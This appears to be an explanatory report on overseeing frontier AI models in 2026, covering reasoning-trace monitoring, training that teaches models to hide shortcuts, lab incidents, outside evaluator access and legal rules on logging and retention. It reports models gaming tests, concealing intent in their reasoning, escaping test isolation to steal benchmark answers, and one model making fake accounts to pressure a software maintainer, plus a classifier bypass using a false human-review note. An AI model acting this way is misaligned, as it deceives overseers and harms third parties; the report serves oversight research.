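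Given these results, it is probably safest to run the monitor twice, with and without the trace, and to investigate if either run raises a flag. This takes more computing power and produces more false positives, but a persuasive explanation in the trace can't prevent a flag from the run that doesn't include it.

### Why customers see only a summary

The provider can choose between those two methods because it has the full trace, which its customers usually lack. Developers withhold traces partly to prevent *distillation*, in which a rival trains its own model on the output of theirs, as the operators linked to Alibaba did with Claude. Full traces are especially useful for distillation because they contain the working as well as the answer.

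**OpenAI** has shown users summaries of its models' reasoning since it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and a wish to monitor the raw reasoning without first training the model to make it presentable. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) adds that unrestricted reasoning may break the company's content rules, and suggests having a separate model summarise or clean it for users. In 2026 OpenAI temporarily asked the AI Security Institute to process full reasoning traces only with OpenAI's models, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI does provide full reasoning with some open-weight models, such as gpt-oss-safeguard.

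Anthropic displayed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. With the Claude 4 models that May, it began returning summaries written by another model and offered full traces by special arrangement. It said the summaries would help prevent misuse. It made an exception for the Mythos 5 incident, publishing the transcript so that others could check its analysis.

Google also replaced the raw text with summaries in 2025. It presented the summaries, which had headings and key details, as a clearer way to follow the model's work.

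A summary may leave out reasoning that the bank needs to see. Anthropic examined training episodes in which Mythos 5 had argued its way around a rule, and the most common argument, at 42%, was that the tests wouldn't check. If the bank's agent wrote this before skipping a security check, a summary might mention only that it had completed the task. The log would still show the agent's actions, but a reviewer would have to notice the missing check.

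Customers can recover some of this oversight without seeing the trace. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a classifier judges each action before it runs. In the September tests, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so similar to an ordinary exercise. Scans of customer-held logs can also detect agents that exceed their users' intentions, as Help Net Security notes. A provider could also run a monitor over the full trace and report the findings to the customer without releasing the text. The customer would have to trust the provider's monitor, but rivals would get little they could copy.

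### How training can spoil the evidence

Reasoning traces are useful to a monitor only while the model has no incentive to leave things out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, called them a "fragile opportunity" for safety.

Reasoning traces are fragile because of how developers train the models that produce them. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes the tests 60% of the time, while a shortcut, such as rewriting the tests, always passes. If a pass earns one point, the honest method averages 0.6 points and the shortcut earns 1. If the developer then subtracts a point whenever a monitor finds the shortcut mentioned in the trace, the shortcut earns nothing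 when the model mentions it but still earns 1 when it doesn't. Training can therefore teach the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while it continues to take them.

OpenAI reported this effect in March 2025. It found that penalising "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and led the model to hide its intent. A team that watched only the traces might conclude that the penalty had worked. Exame describes a related experiment from 2025, in which Anthropic's researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed a planted hint. The models often wrote false justifications for their answers instead of mentioning the hint.

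Developers can also put pressure on the reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. Redwood argues that this significantly weakens confidence in what the model's traces reveal. Sending a grader the whole output instead of only the answer is enough to cause this problem. Developers could test for it by planting a marker in the reasoning and checking whether it reaches the grader.

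Some evidence about deliberate concealment is reassuring. In March 2026, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word, only 0.3% of the time in long traces. However, training can still remove a model's habit of mentioning shortcuts, even if the model never tries to hide anything.

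### The rule, and what it costs

The practical rule is to keep a monitor's verdicts out of the score used for training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. It does use their findings to fix faulty training environments. If a monitor finds that a model can pass by rewriting the tests, engineers may lock the tests, but they should not penalize the model for writing about the idea.

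Developers who follow this rule give up a quick fix. OpenAI acknowledged that training directly on the reasoning may improve performance in the short run. Without that training, engineers have to find the flaw that rewards the misbehaviour, and they may fail. Anthropic, for example, could not identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

Developers can still train on actions. Anthropic has built tasks that cannot be completed legitimately and reward the model only for accepting this. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now calls that a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

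The rule against training models to write presentable reasoning also disadvantages customers. It keeps traces informative for the provider, but it gives developers more reason to hide the raw text, which makes traces less available to customers such as the bank. The rule can't guarantee that traces stay informative, and thezvi points out that indirect pressure may be making them harder to monitor even where developers follow it.

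### Models that only staff can use

A developer's own employees often use a model before anyone else, and with fewer filters. When Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, its engineers were already using it for daily work such as debugging, but the company limited outside access to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that Google planned to give its internal teams a version without the cybersecurity guardrails. Anthropic's internal research model was roughly as capable as Mythos 5.

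Developers have practical reasons to switch the filters off during hacking tests. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, but they would also have stopped the tests, because they react to the instructions for any hacking exercise. With the filters off, the developer depends on the isolation of the test environment and on someone watching the test.

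Isolation has failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over the summer to steal the answers to a benchmark, according to thezvi in *AI #178*. OpenAI presented the escapes largely as a problem of infrastructure and supervision. thezvi considers the models' willingness to act this way the greater problem, and expects supervision to catch less as models get better at hiding what they do. Anthropic says better isolation would also have prevented its own four incidents, but it treats the models' behaviour as a separate failure.

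The companies mostly use other AI systems to monitor their models. Google's monitors read both reasoning and actions, and alert a dedicated response team. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes new measures, including real-time monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Slower, after-the-fact monitoring now covers nearly all of the company's internal use of agents, although the evaluation group METR suspected in October that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

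Confidentiality is easier to settle inside a company than with a bank, because the developer owns the code and the logs. But that ownership also lets the developer decide what outsiders learn. OpenAI disclosed its escapes on 21 July, and Anthropic followed nine days later, after reviewing its own transcripts. Anthropic has since promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia pledged stronger internal controls and monitoring in a voluntary White House accord signed by their heads.

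Those pledges would be easier to assess if each company regularly published how many internal agent runs it had, what share its monitors covered, and how many alerts turned out to be real. These figures would not reveal product plans or code. A low number of confirmed incidents would be hard to interpret without the coverage figure, because a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first search missed one.

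## Letting outsiders check the provider

Even if companies published those figures, outsiders would have to trust them, because the provider holds the logs, runs the monitor and assesses its own performance. A provider can miss a failure without meaning to hide anything, as Anthropic did when it overlooked the contractor platforms in its February risk report.

Preparing for an outside check can expose such failures before the outsider sees any records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found transcripts that the company's first search for break-ins had missed while assembling records in August to share with the nonprofit evaluation group METR. The January break-in was among them.

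An outsider who can see a provider's secrets might leak them, have them stolen or take them to a rival. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues) calls this the "recursive oversight problem", because somebody then has to oversee the overseer. METR (2026) says it sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Attackers still stole one of its API keys in 2026 and later probed its public-facing systems, according to METR's *Updates*. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

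### Learning one answer without seeing everything

*Structured transparency* means designing a check so that the checker learns the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. This is difficult because information is usually bundled with other information. For example, a service that needs only a person's age also learns their name from a passport scan.

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to know what share of the bank's flagged conversations Anthropic's reviewers cleared as harmless. Bluemke and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which would apply here as follows:

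1. **Input privacy.** The auditor's program counts the verdicts in Anthropic's review records, but the auditor can't read the records.
2. **Output privacy.** The answer must not give away individual cases. If reviewers opened only one conversation, a share of 0% or 100% reveals the verdict on it. The program can refuse to answer below a minimum number, or add noise as differential privacy does.
3. **Input verification.** The auditor confirms that the records are genuine. If Anthropic has regularly deposited fingerprints of its log with an outsider, the auditor can also tell whether anyone has removed an entry.
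4. **Output verification.** The auditor confirms that Anthropic ran the agreed program and did not alter the result. Remote attestation can help with this.
5. **Flow governance.** The parties settle who may change the question. The bank, the auditor and Anthropic might each hold one of three keys needed to approve a new program.

Twitter and Microsoft agreed with the governments of the US, France and New Zealand to let outside researchers audit their recommendation algorithms through special software. But the strongest techniques for this kind of audit require a lot of computation. Calculating on data that stays encrypted is demanding even for simple questions.

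The method suits questions that can be written down in advance, such as whether a filter ran on every route into a model. It probably wouldn't have found the January break-in, because nobody knew to ask about it. Finding problems like that requires an investigator who can look around, so the arrangements that AI companies made in 2026 rely mostly on contracts and human judgement.

### Who sees, who redacts and who publishes

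The table compares the main forms of outside checking. The terms for METR's staff at Anthropic come from a Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The terms for OpenAI's assessors come largely from statements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Form | What outsiders see | Who may redact | Who publishes |
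|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own risk report | The public version | The company | The company |
| Government testing of Anthropic's models | Models with safeguards on or off, draft filters, internal documents | Anthropic's account gives no terms | Both sides have published findings |
| METR's October review of a risk report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic, which could also veto the review | METR, if Anthropic allowed it |
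| METR's six staff at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with exceptions | Anthropic, in narrow categories | METR, with no veto on its findings |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Models, data and staff agreed for each assessor | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, within limits |
| Research on Claude usage | Group descriptions and counts | Anthropic, on four agreed grounds | The researchers |

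A company's own report reaches the most readers but gives them few ways to check it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its misalignment assessment, but the reviewer is Anthropic's own model, Claude, rather than an outsider.

Governments began testing models before these reports existed. In November 2024 the US and UK safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, which examined an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the cyber tasks below expert level but 36% of those at apprentice level, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The testers also got answers that the safeguards should have blocked.

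Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access, in which government testers received models with no protection, lists of known vulnerabilities and live classifier scores. The testers found that they could get text past the classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. Another attack disguised harmful exchanges so well that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of patching it. Governments also bring knowledge of espionage and weapons that a company may lack.

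A model without safeguards can also do damage while an outside tester is running it. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had left internet access on, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Outside testers therefore need isolation at least as good as the developer's, though developers' own isolation was not strong in 2026.

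### METR's reviews of the August risk report

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses the part of Anthropic's August report that deals with models acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic cut nothing from the review, and the reviewers did not change any conclusion after Anthropic commented.

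Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reassurance based on limited abilities weakens with each more capable model.

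Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that were missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. An outside reviewer is especially useful here, because METR could correct the public impression without publishing the examples.

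This works less well when the argument depends mostly on hidden evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers can't weigh those findings, so they have to decide how far to trust METR.

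METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know that something is missing. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, had no such right when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring over the summer, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could cut sensitive material without readers knowing.

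### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's staff are to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks but admitted that the comparison is imperfect; one difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

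Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can object publicly without revealing the redacted material. In the November review, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That review had been going on for months, so it may have started under an earlier agreement.

METR also works with Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic therefore withholds details of its models' architecture by default, and the six work separately even from METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects.

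These six can't see customer data either, which should reassure the bank. But that also means they can't read a sample of the bank's flagged conversations to see whether Anthropic's reviewers judged them fairly. Structured transparency would be most useful here, because it lets an auditor check how often staff opened customers' text, and under what authority, without seeing the text.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators one of three levels of access. Those at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR has the highest level.

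Money is another way for a company to influence its checker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, the consulting firm, to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large to depend on one client for its survival, but it still has a lot to lose, since Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) puts each side's expected investment at $1 billion or more over five years.

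### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would also get "employee-like access" to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations with separate agreements.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
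| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no publishing of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers, but also publishes findings |

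The scope of each agreement matters as much as its depth. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. METR's study of a single training run could miss most of those incidents even if it were flawless. thezvi also points out that no assessor is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

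The most restrictive rules on Apollo cover interviews. OpenAI approves a list of employees Apollo may interview. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish anything it learns in discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

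METR proposed in October that developers should allow private interviews with employees. An employee who knows of a problem that nobody wrote down may not want to raise it with the employer listening. OpenAI has some reason to be cautious about such interviews, because an employee can be mistaken or give away a trade secret. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

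OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, sees a retreat from Altman's promise. According to thezvi, the stated reason for the firings involved improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the firings may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an assessor.

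Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further, arguing that an investigation cannot be independent if its subject controls so much of it. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) The four agreements still improve on the summer's terms, at least for Apollo, which can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

Some delay before publishing an assessor's findings is reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems that assessors find. A fixed deadline would keep the provider from using that time to bury a finding.

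Assessors need enough time as well as wider access. A provider could grant every request for documents and still face a shallow check if it allowed only a week. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site. Mother Jones quotes them as saying they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' findings were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

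### Studying how people use Claude

Risk assessors look at the model and the company, while social scientists want to know what people do with the model, and the evidence for that is in private conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026) describes a pilot that let three outside groups study these conversations without reading any of them.

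The groups were a language technology lab at Stanford, a lab at Oxford that studies human information processing, and METR. Each wrote questions about the conversations, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user. Anthropic's grouping system, introduced as Clio, had Claude answer them for every conversation in a sample and then grouped the open-ended answers. The researchers first tested their questions on the public WildChat conversations so they could fix any bad wording before the system processed conversations from Anthropic's users.

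Anthropic's staff then read every group description before passing it on. They could object on grounds of user privacy, information that would help people misuse Claude, company secrets or inaccuracy, but not because a finding was embarrassing. They withheld little:

| Group | Sample, April–May 2026 | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 1.9% | 4.28% |
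| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question, which Anthropic dropped entirely because its wording had probably produced misleading answers. Where the material described misuse, Anthropic left in what users had attempted and cut only explanations of how they had got around its safeguards. It has also published the exact data the researchers received, so others can check their conclusions.

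To test the privacy protections, Anthropic gave the results to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They could not identify anyone, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the description repeated some of the tool's distinctive wording. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

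The Imperial team had only finished results, so its failure is little evidence about whether Cliopatra, the attack in which someone plants conversations beforehand, would work. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, since the attacker wouldn't know the sampling dates or the research questions, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling. That argument is persuasive for an occasional study on unannounced dates, but it would be less so if Anthropic ran the same study on a predictable schedule.

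Researchers rely on Claude to read the conversations, which limits what they can conclude. If they ask it to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however trivial, and the results will exaggerate how often problems occur. Anthropic advises adding an option for "nothing notable". The system's instructions also slightly favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. Researchers can check Claude's answers against the original text for WildChat but not for private conversations, where they can't verify the output as an auditor would want to.

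The sample was also limited to consumer accounts, so it doesn't show how a bank's staff, for example, use the model. The Claude Code users in it had all agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, partly because it trusted them to cope with a rough first version, and it made the final decision on what to share.

### ARC Prize's private questions

Sometimes the tester has information to protect. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of its reasoning test questions private, because a developer could train a model on questions it had seen and the score would then measure memory. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that in June the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 to avoid exposing those questions, which Anthropic would have stored for 30 days.

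The foundation could have relied on Anthropic's promise not to train on retained data. But a test depends on other developers' confidence as well as the foundation's, and those developers might have doubted any high score Fable 5 got afterwards. A rule meant to improve oversight of customers reduced outsiders' ability to check the model. The obstacle may have been temporary, since by November thezvi was reporting that Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test.

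A provider could exempt known testers from retention with little risk, because they send a limited set of questions and have a reputation to protect. But a key can be stolen, as METR's was, and a thief using an exempt key would leave no stored text. Running the test inside attested hardware would be safer in principle, because it could hide the questions from the provider and the weights from the tester.

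### Testing without an invitation

All these outsiders work with the provider's consent. A researcher who tries to jailbreak a model without that consent may be breaking the terms of service, and a classifier can't distinguish that researcher from an attacker. The provider may close the researcher's account or, in theory, sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, or suspend their accounts for doing so. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. OpenAI, which had seen an early draft, extended its existing legal protection to research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research, though Longpre and colleagues still found its scope unclear.

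A company gives up little by protecting researchers from lawsuits, because it can still sue people who acted in bad faith. Protection from suspension is harder to grant, since any attacker can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for applicants, so that the company doesn't choose its own critics. That would amount to another trusted access programme, and freelance researchers would again find it hardest to get in.

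## Checking the arrangement against the law

A developer can choose whether to offer researchers a safe harbour, but the law limits its choices on many other points, and legal requirements can conflict. The table groups the main rules by what they require and shows who must comply.

| Demand | Rule | Who must comply | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
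| Keep | Court preservation orders | Whoever the order names, usually a party to a lawsuit | Case by case |
| Delete | The GDPR, the EU's general privacy law | Whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and the companies working for them | In force |
| Disclose | US law on child sexual abuse material | Online services, including model providers and cloud hosts | In force |
| Disclose | EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force; signing the code is voluntary |
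| Disclose | California's SB 53 | Frontier model developers | In force since January 2026 |
| Disclose | New York's RAISE Act | Frontier model developers | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Restrict | US export controls | The model provider, and customers that pass access on | June's order on Anthropic ended the same month |
| Restrict | US executive order of June 2026 | Model developers that choose to take part | Voluntary |

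### Six months of logs under the AI Act

The AI Act's logging rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which are classified by their purpose, regardless of how capable the model is. A bank's tool for scoring loan applicants is high-risk, but its tool for drafting emails is not, even if both run on Claude Fable 5.2. Many medical devices that use AI are also high-risk.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the systems operate. It does not generally require them to record the wording of prompts or answers. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

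Article 19 (also reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the system's *provider* to keep these logs for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. The Act defines a provider as whoever puts a system on the market or into service under its own name, so a bank that builds a loan-scoring tool on Claude is probably both provider and deployer. Anthropic's 30-day safety log would be too short to meet the bank's six-month duty. Anthropic also wants text to scan, which a bare log of events wouldn't include.

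These duties were to begin in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a credit-scoring system on the market by 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not they are modified.

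A bank therefore has a reason to launch its loan tool before the deadline. But the exemption may not last long. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026, and if regulators treat switching to a new model as a significant change in the tool's design, an ordinary upgrade could make the logging duty apply.

The amendment also gave the EU's AI Office a power that resembles a court's preservation order. When one company supplies both a model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Office can make the company keep all the data needed to check compliance with the Act. The provision doesn't limit how long the company can be made to keep the data, but the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

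Another part of the amendment gives providers a reason to monitor use. Since 2 December 2026, they may not supply systems that foreseeably produce realistic sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists abuse detection as a possible safeguard but states that any tracking of misuse must comply fully with privacy law. It doesn't specify how much tracking is allowed, so providers have to work that out under the GDPR.

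### What the GDPR lets a provider keep

The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, but sets no fixed number of days. *The principle of retention limitation*, guidance from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, the CNPD, quotes a recital that calls for keeping this period to a "strict minimum". *How long should personal data be held*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains that organisations must also take account of other laws that require them to keep records.

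The first step is to decide who is legally responsible for the log. When a bank sends prompts to Anthropic, the bank is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how to use the data, and Anthropic is its *processor*, which follows instructions. But a provider that keeps the text to catch attackers does so for its own purpose, so it may be a controller for that log and need its own legal basis.

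The likeliest ground is *legitimate interest*. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the board of European privacy regulators, describes a three-step test. For a safety log it would work roughly like this:

1. **Is the interest legitimate?** It must be lawful, precisely stated and real. The board gives improving threat detection in an information system as an example, so looking for stolen keys should pass.
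2. **Is the log necessary?** It must serve the purpose, and there must be no less intrusive way to do so. Regulators are to pay particular attention to the amount of data.
3. **Do people's rights outweigh the interest?** This depends on what the data reveals, what could happen to the people in it and what they reasonably expect. A loan applicant whose name appears in a bank's prompt may never have heard of Anthropic.

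The second step looks hardest for Anthropic to satisfy. It has not shown publicly that it needs to keep text for 30 days, and its own customer-hosted system suggests that a less intrusive method exists, at least for organisations eligible to use it. A regulator could reasonably ask why Anthropic has to store everyone else's text. Anthropic could fairly answer that a small company has no security team to handle the alerts, but that wouldn't explain why it keeps the text for 30 days.

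Safeguards such as narrow staff access and automatic deletion help with the third step, though the board won't count measures that the GDPR requires anyway. The GDPR generally forbids processing health data unless a separate exception applies, so a hospital's provider cannot rely on legitimate interest alone.

The European Commission proposed making legitimate interest a more explicit legal basis for AI processing, but the Council's compromise text of May 2026 deleted the provision, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). That reform is separate from the AI Act amendment and was still under negotiation in June.

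### The New York Times and the deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023 over the use of its articles. During the case, a US court overrode both OpenAI's promise to delete chats and the wishes of the users who had deleted them.

In January 2025 the news publishers asked for an order preserving all of OpenAI's output logs. The magistrate judge, Wang, refused, but recalls in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) asking OpenAI at the time whether it could instead set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI resisted a "carte blanche, preserve everything request" and cited privacy laws around the world. By May the company still had not told the court whether it would set the material aside voluntarily, and the publishers had argued that the number of deleted conversations was significant.

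On 13 May Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, expressly including chats that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the court wanted to learn whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement. This was plausible, since someone who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well delete the chat.

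Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, set out which customers the order reached.

| Covered | Exempt |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API customers on standard terms | API customers with ZDR |

The order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. OpenAI did store enterprise customers' text, but the court clarified on 27 May that the order did not cover them. Individuals, who had no contract negotiated by a lawyer, got the least protection.

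ZDR does not completely protect data from court orders, however. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered the operator of TorrentSpy, a search site for file sharing, to start keeping data that had existed only briefly in its servers' memory.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, through an agreement with the publishers. It kept the data it had already set aside from April to September in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. European privacy law is the likely reason, though it had not prevented months of extra storage. OpenAI also continued to preserve outputs from accounts that the two sides had agreed on.

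The publishers also wanted to read ordinary chats. They first sought 120 million logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025)). In November 2025 OpenAI nevertheless asked the court to withdraw an order to produce the 20 million. It argued that the judge had not discussed whether the request was relevant or proportionate (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). Wang rejected the objection in early December, finding the de-identified records relevant (eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025)). District judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026.

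OpenAI claimed that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case. If so, the publishers would receive about 2,000 relevant conversations and 19,998,000 irrelevant ones. The publishers answered that a random sample shows how common infringement is only if it includes chats without any. But a program could have counted the matches and released the totals, as in structured transparency, and far fewer private conversations would have left the company. Removing names protects privacy less than it seems to, since people often describe their job, town and illness in the same chat.

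### Events that companies must report

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but it doesn't require them to look for it. This rule is compatible with ZDR. A scanner can catch an image while the request is running, and the provider can then keep and report that image while storing nothing else. Since 2024, a company that files a report has had to preserve the report's contents for a year.

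It is less clear what happens when a provider's scanner reports only a category and a severity, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. The company would know that something was wrong without seeing the content. A provider that adopts such a design should decide in advance who opens the file and who reports it.

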